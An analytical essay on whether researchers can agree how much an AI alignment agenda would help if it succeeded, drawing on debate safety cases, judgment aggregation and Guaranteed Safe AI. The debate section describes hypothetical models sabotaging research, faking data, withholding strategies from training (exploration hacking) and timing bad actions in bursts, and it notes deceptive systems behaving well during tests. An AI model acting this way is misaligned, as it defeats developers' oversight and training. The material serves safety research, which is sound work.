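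Nobody resolved the cruxes, and Rice and Manheim didn't try to. Their paper gives no probabilities and describes no result that would show B or D to be false. The list of arguments may also have been too short. A commenter on *Plausible cases for HRAD work* objected that all three worlds start from HRAD and work forwards. One could instead start from an aligned AGI and work backwards to the smallest amount of research it would need beyond what the mainstream will do anyway. HRAD might be an urgent part of that research without being enough for anyone to build an agent.

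MIRI has since moved away from this kind of research. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), MIRI had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time. That is a judgement about the chance of success (s), and MIRI could have made it without changing its opinion of what success would be worth.

### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out a much more detailed chain of claims. All four authors work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This one is a sketch because it concerns a hypothetical system and often relies on research that nobody has done yet.

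Debate is a method for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and the developers reward the winner. They hope that a debater can do better by exposing a falsehood than by telling one. A full debate would be a huge tree of arguments and counterarguments, so the debaters follow a single branch, narrowing the dispute until the judge has only a small question to decide. Buhl and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, in which one game between strong players is good evidence about which moves were best, even though it covers almost none of the possible games.

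In theory, if the debaters had unlimited computing power and played perfectly, debate would let a judge with modest resources settle questions far beyond what the judge could work out alone. With realistic computing power, a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can feasibly find. In older versions of debate, the honest side loses if it can't point to the flaw. The sketch relies on a newer version in which one system, Alice, breaks an answer into smaller claims, and the other, Bob, assigns each claim a probability. The sketch expresses optimism that obfuscated arguments will lose under these rules, but lists this as an open question.

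The hypothetical system is slightly superhuman and does AI research inside the company that built it. Developers send questions to a copy of it in a datacentre with no outside connection. It works for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger in the sketch is that the system sabotages the research, for instance by faking data. To show that it won't, the developers would have to defend four claims:

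1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, so neither debater could do much better by changing its overall policy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. While the system is in use, continued training keeps its error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

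The greatest threat to the first claim is exploration hacking. Developers can reinforce only the strategies that a model tries, so a model might keep a highly rewarded strategy from being reinforced by never trying it. For example, it might withhold a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Developers would need evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards, which Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee. One suggestion is to keep training Bob without training Alice further. If Alice's rewards don't fall much, that is evidence that Alice wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues list several such ideas but say that they don't know how to get robust guarantees. They also write that their view of exploration hacking as the main way for training to go wrong is "mostly a hunch".

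The second claim is indirect because people can't check superhuman answers against the truth. It compares debate with an imagined process, M, that would produce every possible argument and counterargument and consult simulated human judges about each branch. Running M would take an impractical amount of computation. Debate is meant to reach nearly the same answers with far less computation, and developers might be able to prove mathematically that it does. M's answers, in turn, are meant to be mostly true.

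It is much harder to prove that M finds the truth. A scientist's sense of which experiments are worth doing may come from long experience and be impossible to defend step by step. Because the judges never see the whole argument, a false conclusion may also survive if a term changes meaning from one small claim to the next. Human judges may make systematic mistakes, which the authors expect to be among the hardest problems in the case. And because real debates only approximate M, small errors in the probabilities must not change the answer. The authors leave blank the space for evidence that this holds. Their version of debate should give no answer when the answer is unstable, so instability would make the system less useful rather than unsafe.

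The last two claims depend on the setting. Developers would continue to judge the system's actions by debate and retrain it regularly, so they could correct it if its behavior began to change. A few errors would also have to be tolerable. Suppose the system takes 10,000 actions per run, an average of 0.1% of them are bad, and sabotaging a paper takes at least 50 bad actions. An average of 10 bad actions per run doesn't rule out sabotage, because the system could take none in four runs out of five and 50 in the fifth. The argument therefore relies on retraining quickly enough to prevent such bursts.

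As a final check in the sketch, the developers hold several debates about each finished paper and use the paper only if it passes them all. If each debate missed a false paper with probability 0.1, and the misses were independent, all five of five debates would miss one false paper in 100,000. A paper that exploits a bias shared by all the judges could still pass every time.

#### How much of the conditional claim this makes checkable

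Buhl and colleagues state their result as a conditional, since they identify open problems that, if solved, could turn the sketch into a compelling argument. They group them into five areas:

- Better debate rules, which defeat obfuscated arguments, need less computing power, do not depend on stable answers, catch terms that change their meaning, and allow for human bias.
- Experiments on whether debate works in practice. Existing ones have mostly used simple rules and a single dataset.
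- Exploration hacking.
- High-stakes uses, in which even one error could be catastrophic.
- The gap between giving honest answers and acting as people intend.

This is a big improvement on the HRAD debate. A mathematician can look for a mistake in a proof that debate approximates M, and a psychologist can measure how often judges are wrong on questions with known answers, without either needing an opinion on the whole agenda. Anyone who rejects the conclusion can say which claim they reject, and the sketch already lists many possible reasons ("defeaters") for doing so.

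But the chain ends with one company's research system not sabotaging its work, and the question in the 2022 proposal is about aligning AGI. The authors concede that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be in low-stakes settings. They mainly hope that people could use early AGI, in careful conditions, to do the research needed to align its successors. That adds at least two claims to the chain: that this research succeeds and that developers apply it. If each claim has a 0.8 chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all of them are true is 0.41 for four claims and 0.26 for six. Checking the first four, however thoroughly, would give us no evidence about the other two.

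The sketch also moves some disagreements from c to s. If success for the debate agenda means solving all five groups of problems, including high-stakes uses, almost everyone could agree that success would help. A sceptic would instead argue that the agenda will fail because nobody will find exploration guarantees. If success means only a debate game that rewards honesty in theory, it is more likely but would help much less.

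Some of the assumptions already face contrary evidence. Buhl and colleagues report that debate has made judges more accurate in experiments where the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but so far not in experiments where the judges had as much information, or nearly as much. This matters because a superhuman debater's advantage may come from its reasoning rather than from information the judge lacks. Obfuscated arguments have also appeared in debates between people.

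*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the use of safety cases in alignment more generally. In industries such as aviation, engineers have long used them to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. According to the paper, alignment researchers have borrowed the name but mostly develop a system first and then argue that it is safe to deploy. This criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, which specifies how developers should train the system and continues the training during use. The sketch is more open to criticism for how it handles hazards. It mentions three kinds of harm that the agent could do but works through only research sabotage, and it leaves the argument for the copy that advises developers to a separate safety case.

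In an older survey, *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen kinds of argument on how practical they were, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would still apply to very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three, which suggests that the gaps aren't peculiar to debate. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining independent arguments, so that a developer could make a decent case even if each had flaws. This would replace one long chain of claims with several parallel ones, but it would help much less if they all failed for the same reason.

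By May 2025, Google DeepMind had committed to producing safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to producing similar documents. Such a document could be useful even if its argument fails. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* describes a safety case as an "if-then decision procedure": if developers can't make a convincing case for deploying a system, people have a reason to make them stop.

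### Two standard forms

The debate sketch fills more than a dozen pages, and few agendas will get that much attention. Shorter forms might at least make theories of change easier to compare. A commenter on *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, the 2023 edition of the annual survey, complained that it was often unclear what the cruxes were between different views, or even whether two people were thinking about the same thing.

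*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposed a questionnaire for researchers to fill in about their own papers. Seven of its fifteen questions call for a written answer, and eight are boxes to tick. The first eight questions cover how the work is meant to reduce existential risks (x-risks), which could permanently curtail humanity's potential, whether directly or indirectly. They also cover the future scenario in which the work could prevent a sudden, large loss of life, and what might stop it from helping. For example, a researcher ticks a box if the method depends on human reliability, or if it would make an AI system much less useful, since competing developers might then refuse to adopt it. The next six questions cover whether the work also advances AI capabilities, and the last is for anything else.

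The instructions for the first question suggest that researchers say what would change their minds (their cruxes). Another question is how their own work could hasten dangerous AI. These are good questions, but researchers have an incentive to go easy on their own work when answering them.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's sheet has a separate question about "diffuse effects" because they didn't want to require researchers to give a chain of claims. They argued that older methods of safety analysis, which trace an accident back to a root cause, miss much of what makes complex systems fail. Feedback loops, competitive pressure, the cost of safety features and an organisation's attitude to safety can all contribute without directly causing a particular accident. If researchers had to link their work directly to a specific failure, work on these factors would look useless.

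Their example of anomaly detection, which flags unusual inputs or behaviour, shows why describing a theory of change as a single chain can mislead. Anomaly detection can reveal a new fault, trigger a fail-safe, and make inspections cheaper, and any one of these might prevent an accident. Layered safeguards also combine differently from links in a chain. If three independent safeguards each stop 80% of failures, only 0.8% of failures get past all three, whereas a chain of three independent links, each with an 80% chance of holding, breaks almost half the time.

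Diffuse effects are a fair objection to insisting on a single chain, but they are too easy to claim. Someone could say that almost any safety paper improves attitudes to safety a little, and nobody could easily show otherwise. Several short chains would be better, such as "this makes monitoring cheaper, so more developers will monitor their systems", because people can check whether the first half is true and ask developers about the second.

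In the shallow reviews, outsiders describe whole agendas. A typical entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* gives a one-sentence summary, a theory of change, the researchers involved, estimated staff numbers, recent publications, funding and any critiques the reviewers found. It also names the "orthodox" alignment problems the agenda could help with. *Orthodox Problems* (Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025) links 24 agendas to the problem that human values are fragile and hard to specify, but only six to the problem that a system pursuing a goal has reasons to resist shutdown or modification.

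Another field, the "target case", classifies agendas roughly by how hard they assume alignment will be. This is a crude version of stating c separately for an easy problem and a hard one. Two people could agree that an agenda is for the optimistic case and disagree only about whether alignment will be that easy.

The theories of change vary widely in quality. According to one entry in the 2024 review, a group that studies how neural networks learn does its research and then "someone else uses this work to do something safety related". That may be accurate, but it omits the most important link, which is how the work would improve safety. Another agenda is to monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Arb Research identifies the weak point of this agenda as its reliance on the written reasoning staying faithful to what the model is really doing, even under pressure from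 training.

For the post-training that most large laboratories do, both reviews list about a dozen assumptions instead of a chain of claims. These include that progress will be smooth, that models will learn roughly human concepts, and that deception is hard for a model that hasn't practised it. If there were exactly twelve, all necessary, and each had a 0.9 chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all would hold would be about 0.28. But the 2024 entry marks this theory of change as "imputed", meaning the reviewers supplied it. Practitioners might say they need only half of the assumptions, or that they expect to notice when one fails and change their methods.

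| | X-risk sheet | Shallow review entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who fills it in | The researchers who did the work | Outsiders, in an hour or two |
| How the work would help | Direct effects, diffuse effects and a future scenario | A theory of change and the problems it might help with |
| What it depends on | Four boxes to tick | The target case, and sometimes a list of assumptions |
| Effect on AI capabilities | Six questions | No regular field |
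| Objections | The researchers' own | Links to other people's critiques |
| Probability of each link | No question | No field |

The two forms would work better together. An agenda's researchers know which assumptions they rely on, and outsiders are more likely to notice the ones that look doubtful. The researchers could write the chain and give a probability for each link, assuming the earlier links hold, and critics could then add their own probabilities for the same links.

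## What kind of consensus is meant and what it would settle

An agenda's researchers and critics will rarely assign matching probabilities to the same chain of claims. *Disagreements about Alignment* calls for consensus on questions such as whether an agenda would help if it succeeded, but it doesn't specify how many people must agree, how closely, or for what reasons. These details affect what a funder could do with the result.

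### Agreeing on beliefs, on what matters, and for different reasons

Unanimity is the strictest standard, and a single holdout could block it in a field where researchers disagree as much as Soares and Christiano do. A large majority is easier to get. Both standards specify how many people must agree, but not what they must agree on.

Political theorists have looked at that second question closely. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, divide a person's view of a policy into values, beliefs about what the policy would do, and a preference for or against it. Their example is the Bloomfield Track, a disputed road through World Heritage rainforest in northern Australia:

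| | What matters most | Effect of the road | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatists | The local community | Helps the community | Keep it |
| Preservationists | The environment | Harms the environment | Close it |
| Optimists | The environment, though the community matters too | Helps the environment, for example by attracting tourists who come to value it | Keep it |

Preservationists and Optimists rank the same value highest but want opposite things because they disagree about the road's effects. Pragmatists want the same thing as Optimists, but for different reasons.

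The claim that an alignment agenda would help if it succeeded is a belief about what an action would bring about. Dryzek and Niemeyer call agreement on such beliefs epistemic consensus. People who reach it may still have different values and vote differently on a grant.

Dryzek and Niemeyer also describe a weaker kind of agreement, which they call meta-consensus. For beliefs, this means people accept each other's views as credible and relevant without sharing them. Suppose one researcher puts c for ELK (the plan to make an AI system's hidden knowledge available to its overseers) at 0.01 and another puts it at 0.20. They have a meta-consensus if each thinks the other's number is reasonable and both accept that the answer depends on whether there will be a sharp left turn. Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007), in *The Ends of Deliberation*, propose meta-consensus as an ideal result of public deliberation.

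People with opposed moral views can work out a plan together without settling their disagreement. In Colorado, 60 to 70 people, including gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights, met for months to advise the state on HIV and AIDS. All of them wanted less suffering and death, but according to Dryzek and Niemeyer, this shared interest didn't get them past an impasse. They made progress once each side accepted that prevention had to suit people with different moral views. The plan included moral education in schools, which the activists still disliked, and sexually explicit material aimed at gay men, which the fundamentalists still disliked.

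Some of what ojorgensen wanted is this kind of consensus. The post suggests a conference where people try to pinpoint which part of Christiano's case for ELK they reject, rather than look for common ground. But the two researchers with a meta-consensus about ELK still differ by a factor of twenty over how much its success would help. The proposal's third task is consensus on the conditional claim itself, which requires their estimates to be closer than that.

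Researchers can reach this consensus without having the same reasons. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such agreements "incompletely theorized". In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) observed that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. In his Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, he suggested that such agreements matter well beyond the law, including in democratic discussion. Two alignment researchers could similarly agree that a lie detector for AI models would help, one because developers would audit finished models with it and the other because they would use it during training.

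Having different reasons can make an agreement more robust, since the detector may still be worth having if one of its uses fails. But it can also lead to disagreement when someone has to act on the agreement. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's worry about religious toleration. Some Christians support it because each person answers to God for his or her own beliefs, while followers of John Stuart Mill support it because ideas should compete freely. Waldron thinks the two groups mean slightly different things by toleration, and that these lead to different conclusions in exactly the disputes toleration is supposed to settle. Similarly, a lie detector good enough for audits may not work in training, so the two researchers should write down their reasons and check that the success condition covers both uses.

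The usefulness of a consensus also depends on how specific its wording is. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) distinguishes agreements on abstract formulas, such as freedom of speech, from agreements on particular practices. Agreeing on an abstract formula helps people found a state before they have settled what speech the law will protect. "Interpretability would contribute to alignment" is a similar formula. Jha and colleagues trace the tension between different ideals of alignment partly to different views of where the threat comes from, so people who fear different disasters could all accept the sentence and still want different research. Agreement about a specific result on a specific class of systems would be harder to reach, but a funder could use it.

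### What the Singapore Consensus asserts

Researchers have already produced one prominent agreement on research directions. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to identify priorities for AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents the result. An eight-person committee wrote a draft based on the International AI Safety Report and earlier lists of priorities, then revised it over several rounds of comments. The contributors, who each took part as individuals, included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, several governments' AI safety institutes, and Chinese universities.

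The document sorts technical research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. Its topics include better tests for dangerous capabilities, interpretability, and ways for weaker systems to oversee stronger ones. Song and colleagues describe the contents as "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". They mention no vote in their account of the process and do not say how many people supported each topic.

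Their one claim about contribution is that technical solutions are "necessary" but "not sufficient" for the overall safety of AI. This claim is about technical work as a whole, so it doesn't imply that any particular topic on the list is necessary, or that success in it would make much difference to AGI. Someone could support better tests because they would reduce cyberattacks next year, and still expect them to be useless against a superhuman system that can detect when people are testing it. The contributors include Malo Bourgon of MIRI, Soares's institute, and people who work on agendas that Soares criticised, but we can't infer from this that they agree about c.

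The contributors could not have agreed on every value of c without first settling some large disagreements. Song and colleagues acknowledge that some experts find it implausible that people will lose control of AI, while others find it likely. Someone who finds it implausible will think that few agendas could make it much less likely. Song and colleagues recommend trying to quantify the probability of success for each of the most promising control strategies. They mean the chance that a strategy works when people rely on it, which is closer to c than to s, the chance that researchers manage to develop it. The document contains no such estimates.

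A second meeting, in May 2026, brought the number of countries to 13. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) added a fourth area, societal resilience, because the past year's incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It also came closer to setting priorities by listing the research directions that "experts judge most urgent" for each of seven policy problems, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It doesn't rank the directions within each list or the seven problems.

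A problem's urgency is also different from how much new research would contribute to solving it. Bengio and colleagues judge that the science of child safety is comparatively mature, and that the main obstacles are limited standardisation and adoption, and safeguards that people can easily remove. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, another good detection method might contribute little until companies use the ones they have, even though child safety is as urgent as any problem on the list.

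Bengio and colleagues hope that the consensus will inform research funding. It can help a funder notice a neglected topic, or answer a trustee who doubts that serious people care about it. But the funder would need some idea of s and c to decide whether research on loss of control should get a tenth of the budget or half. The Singapore Consensus resembles the Colorado plan in that people with very different expectations can accept a package that includes what each of them thinks is important.

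### When majorities contradict each other

A panel that wanted more than a package might vote on each claim about an agenda. Suppose three people consider whether it will succeed, whether it will contribute if it succeeds, and whether it will contribute. (They ignore anything it might contribute by failing.)

| | It will succeed | If it succeeds, it will contribute | It will contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
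| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel's collective judgments are inconsistent, even though no individual member has made a mistake in logic. The panel accepts that the agenda will succeed and that success would contribute, but denies that the agenda will contribute.

Legal scholars discovered this problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a court that must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Two of the three judges think there was a contract, and two think the defendant's behaviour would have broken one, but only one judge thinks both. The defendant loses if the court votes on each issue and draws the conclusion from the results, but wins if it votes directly on liability.

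In a longer argument, each premise can have majority support even though nobody accepts the conclusion. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Two of them think the danger is serious, two think the device would work, and two think they could bear the loss of pay. All three reject the plan, because each doubts a different one of these claims. The same could happen to a theory of change. If ten researchers assess a chain of ten links and each rejects a different one, each link has the support of nine researchers, but nobody believes the whole chain. So 90% support for each link in a long chain is a much weaker form of consensus than 90% support for a single claim.

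List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. They considered procedures that meet three conditions:

- The procedure works for any combination of individually rational opinions.
- It gives everyone's opinion the same weight.
- It treats every proposition alike, so that the group's judgment on each depends only on how people judged that proposition, and in the same way throughout.

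No such procedure can guarantee that the group's judgments will be complete, consistent and closed under logic (the group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). A group has to give up something, and it could do so by putting one person in charge or by letting the votes on some propositions decide the rest. A three-member alignment panel that voted only on success and the conditional might conclude that the agenda will contribute even though two members deny it. But people may disagree about which propositions should decide the others. Someone who is very confident that no current agenda will matter might start from that belief and become more doubtful about the conditional.

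Consensus on the conditional removes the contradiction. If all three people accept that success would contribute, then anyone who expects success must also expect a contribution. So if a majority expects success, a majority also expects a contribution. If most people expect failure, the panel can accept the conditional and reject both "it will succeed" and "it will contribute" without contradicting itself.

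Near-unanimous agreement can be enough. Suppose 95 out of 100 researchers accept the conditional and 60 expect success. At least 55 must accept both, so a majority will also expect a contribution. If only 51 expected success, the overlap could be as small as 46, and the contradiction could return. Groups can also avoid the contradiction by requiring larger majorities. According to List and Pettit, a group voting on k propositions stays consistent if it accepts only those that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. For the three propositions in the table, this is more than two thirds. Ana, Ben and Chloe would then have no collective opinion on any of them, since each claim and its denial gets at most two votes out of three.

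Another way out concerns the meaning of "if". In *Judgement aggregation by quota rules*, Dietrich and List study procedures that accept a proposition when its support reaches a threshold, which may differ between propositions. A panel could require unanimity for the conditional and a simple majority for everything else. Suppose two people expect the agenda to fail but think success would help, while a third expects it to succeed and contribute nothing. The panel would then deny that the agenda will succeed, that it will contribute, and that it will contribute if it succeeds.

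With the material conditional, that combination is contradictory, because denying the conditional would commit the panel to saying that the agenda will succeed. With the counterfactual reading that the 2022 proposal needs, the panel can consistently hold that the agenda will fail and that it wouldn't have helped even if it had succeeded. Dietrich (2010), in *The possibility of judgment aggregation on agendas with subjunctive implications*, proved more generally that for many realistic sets of propositions, the impossibility results no longer apply when "if a then b" has its subjunctive meaning, and suitable thresholds produce group judgments that are consistent and complete.

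A unanimity rule can still produce an awkward result. If Ana and Ben accepted all three claims and Chloe rejected them all, the panel would hold that the agenda will succeed and will contribute, but deny that it will contribute if it succeeds. It would be more sensible to record the conditional as undecided until nearly everyone accepts it.

### Averaging probabilities

Researchers usually have degrees of confidence, which List and Pettit set aside as a separate problem. Combining them by averaging runs into a similar difficulty.

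Suppose one person gives an agenda a 0.8 chance of success and thinks that a good outcome would have a probability of 0.2 if it succeeded. Another person's numbers are 0.1 and 0.9. The average of 0.2 and 0.9 is 0.55. But someone might instead average the two people's whole pictures of the future and work out the conditional probability from the result:

| | Success | Success and a good outcome | Good outcome given success |
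|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Second person | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Average of the first two columns | 0.45 | 0.125 | 0.125 / 0.45 = 0.28 |

The second method gives the first person eight times as much weight, because that person thought success eight times as likely. This weighting is appropriate once we learn that the agenda has succeeded, because its success would suggest that the first person understands the subject better and that their other opinions deserve more attention.

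To assess the conditional claim, we should instead suppose that somebody makes the agenda succeed. Supposing this gives us no evidence about which of the two people was right, so they should keep equal weight. If each would give the same probability of a good outcome whether they learned of the success or imagined bringing it about, the appropriate figure is 0.55. The choice matters because sceptics about s often have the most interesting views on c. Someone who thinks that completely reverse-engineering a frontier model would be wonderful but is nearly impossible has almost no influence on the figure of 0.28.

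Averaging s and c separately can also mislead a funder. Suppose one reviewer puts s at 0.8 and c at 0.05, and another puts s at 0.1 and c at 0.40. Both think that pursuing the agenda would raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.04. But their average s is 0.45 and their average c is 0.225, which multiply to about 0.10, two and a half times the figure both reviewers accept. It is better to multiply each reviewer's s and c first and then average the products.

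Neither problem arises when people agree on the conditional. If both people in the table had put the probability of a good outcome given success at 0.6, both methods would produce 0.6, whatever they thought of the chance of success. If both reviewers had put c at 0.2, the funder could average their values of s and multiply by 0.2 without distorting the result.

### What an agreed contribution settles

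The gain from pursuing an agenda is s × c. The chance of success, s, can't be more than 1, so the gain can't be more than c. If researchers agree that c is 0.001, even certain success would improve the odds by only a tenth of a percentage point. They can then drop the agenda without discussing s, unless it takes very few resources or they expect to learn something useful from failure.

Agreeing on a high value of c settles much less. If people agree that c is 0.3, the gain could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.3, and it would be only 0.003 if the agenda had a 1% chance of success. Agreeing that an agenda "would meaningfully contribute", without giving a number, settles even less. So the agreement ojorgensen hoped for is most useful to a funder when people agree that the agenda would not meaningfully contribute even if it succeeded.

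Agreeing on c for two agendas can sometimes settle which has the larger gain, even when people disagree about s. Suppose an ambitious agenda has a c of 0.3 and a modest one has a c of 0.05. The modest agenda has the larger gain only if it is more than six times as likely to succeed, which is impossible if the ambitious agenda's chance of success is above one in six. Two people who put that agenda's s at 0.2 and 0.8 would therefore both rank the ambitious agenda higher.

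Funders rarely have to choose one agenda and abandon the rest, however. They decide where the next million dollars should go, and this depends on how much the money would raise each agenda's chance of success. Here is an invented example, in which extra money helps less and less and the two agendas don't affect each other:

| | Rise in s, ambitious | Gain, with c = 0.3 | Rise in s, modest | Gain, with c = 0.05 |
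|---|---|---|---|---|
| First million | 0.04 | 0.012 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Second million | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| Third million | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| Fourth million | 0.005 | 0.0015 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

With four million to spend, the funder gains the most, 0.027, by giving two million to each agenda. Spending everything on the ambitious agenda would yield 0.0225, and on the modest one, 0.014. The modest agenda gets half the money even though its success would be worth only a sixth as much.

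Another funder might accept both values of c but think that money would raise the ambitious agenda's chance of success by only a quarter as much. The ambitious agenda's first million would then be worth 0.003 and its second 0.0015, so for this funder no split would be better than giving it one million and the modest agenda three. Because the two funders agree on c, they disagree only about what researchers can do with more money, but that can still leave them disagreeing about half of the ambitious agenda's grant.

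*Disagreements about Alignment* also raises the question of how much of the field's "research budget" should go to inventing new agendas. Agreed values of c would help answer this too. If every existing agenda had a low c, there would be a strong case for paying people to look for others, as Shimi was trying to do with Refine, an incubator for new alignment research. If several had a high c but a low chance of success, hiring more people to work on those would probably be better.

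The field may have to act before it agrees. ojorgensen suggested that the people likely to be in charge when AGI is close should consider in advance how they would choose a strategy without agreement, perhaps by learning from fields such as international relations. One fallback is to average individual estimates, which can lead to a different decision than following the majority. Suppose 18 out of 20 researchers put an agenda's c at zero and the other two put it at 0.3. The average is 0.03, more than half the value of the modest agenda above, which got two million dollars. If 18 put it at 0.3 and two put it at zero, the average would be 0.27, and the two sceptics would hardly affect the decision. A 90% majority can therefore justify treating an agenda as useful, but it is a poor reason to deny an agenda all funding.

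The danger is greater if people have copied their opinions from one another. ojorgensen's most serious worry about the project was that unreasonable criticism might rule out a promising approach, especially if researchers defer to one another and one person's poor judgment spreads. If 17 of those 18 sceptics had adopted the view of the eighteenth, a respected colleague, the field would have only three independent opinions, one at zero and two at 0.3, with an average of 0.2.

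## Whether conditional claims are easier to agree on

Voting and averaging are ways of coping with disagreement. In *Disagreements about Alignment*, ojorgensen hoped to reduce it by giving researchers a question that doesn't require them to agree on which agenda is most promising. But a question can be narrower without being easier to agree on. The case for "easier" rests on three premises, and each faces an objection:

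| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| Judging c, how much success would help, takes fewer predictions than judging promise, which also depends on s, the chance of success | The prediction it leaves out is the one with the most evidence |
| Researchers who dispute an agenda mostly dispute whether it is feasible | They often doubt that it would be useful too |
| Researchers can grant a rival's conditional claim at no cost | The cost may come later, and a concession that costs nothing may not mean much |

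### Fewer predictions, but harder ones

Anyone who estimates an agenda's promise has to estimate c along the way, so it seems that people should disagree about promise at least as much as about c. This is true only under a certain condition. Suppose we measure disagreement by the variance of people's estimates, after taking logarithms so that a tenfold difference counts the same anywhere on the scale. Since promise is s × c,

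variance of log(promise) = variance of log(s) + variance of log(c) + 2 × covariance of log(s) and log(c)

If people's views on s and c are unrelated, the covariance is zero. With a variance of 0.25 for s and 0.16 for c, the variance for promise is then 0.41, so c is much easier to agree on than promise. But if people who think success is likely also tend to think it would achieve little, the covariance is negative. With a covariance of −0.15, the variance for promise is only 0.11, so people disagree more about c than about promise.

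This can easily happen when people define success differently, since a higher bar for success lowers s and usually raises c. The premise is therefore much more likely to hold once everyone agrees on what success means.

The objection about evidence is harder to answer. A person estimating whether researchers will build a lie detector for AI models by 2030 can look at how well existing detectors work and how fast they have improved, and in 2030 everyone will find out who was right. People estimating c have no comparable record of how AGI systems turned out with and without lie detectors, so little can correct their mistakes.

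Agreement reached while an agenda looks hopeless might not last. It is easy to tell a rival that a complete reverse-engineering of a frontier model would be wonderful when you are sure that nobody will manage it. If the gain from success, c, is 0.3 and the chance of success, s, is 0.01, the expected gain is only 0.003, and no funder is likely to move money because of your concession. If a breakthrough then raises s to 0.2, the expected gain becomes 0.06, and the same concession is an argument for funding your rival instead of you. You may then find doubts about c that you had no reason to raise before.

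### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Guaranteed Safe AI is a good test of whether disputes are mostly about feasibility, because its critics have set out their objections in detail. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use the name for a family of agendas that aim to give AI systems quantitative guarantees of safety. Each has three components:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
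- A safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or something similar that others can audit.

Suppose an AI system controls an electricity grid. The world model might describe how the grid responds when the system switches a power line off, and the specification might limit the yearly probability of a major blackout to one in 10,000. The AI system proposes a plan, and the grid carries it out only if the verifier can show that the plan keeps the risk within that limit. Otherwise a simpler, trusted controller takes over. The verifier checks the plan, so nobody needs to understand the AI system's internal workings.

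The guarantee can vary in strength. It might be a proof that the system will never violate the specification, a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit which would become correct with enough computing power. All of these are relative to the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that dangerous enough systems will need guarantees of this kind because testing can't provide them. Testers may miss a serious fault, and a deceptive system may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare today's AI to the bridges of the 1870s, which engineers built before they had a deeper theory of what kept bridges up. About a quarter of those bridges collapsed within a decade.

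The best-known written critique is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Formal verification means proving that a system, usually a computer program, meets a mathematical specification. Dickson makes five objections, which bear on s and c in different ways:

| Objection | What it disputes |
|---|---|
| Proofs apply to systems of symbols, while AI acts in the physical world | s, if success means a guarantee about the world; c, if it means a proof about a model |
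| The most serious threats are too complex to model | s for those threats; c if researchers succeed only with simpler ones |
| Nobody can measure the starting conditions in enough detail | s |
| AI won't speed up the modelling enough until superintelligence arrives, which is too late | s, if success has a deadline; c, if it doesn't |
| Nobody can easily check that a proof describes the machine in front of them | c |

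Most of Dickson's argument is about feasibility. For instance, Dalrymple and colleagues hoped to limit the risk that a machine for synthesising DNA would make something harmful. Dickson replies that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a whole human body, with some 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes.

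Dickson's objection about checking the machine is different, because it applies even if the proof is correct. The buyer of a DNA synthesiser would still have to confirm that its circuits matched the ones in the proof and contained no backdoor. Someone using a chatbot over the internet could not confirm anything about the computer running it. Even a perfect proof might therefore achieve little without continuous physical inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

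Dickson's discussion of Mars landings also shows that a complete success can contribute only modestly. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover in 2021. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. If verification removed all the software risk and nothing else changed, the chance of failure would fall from 0.5 to 0.4, so c would be 0.1.

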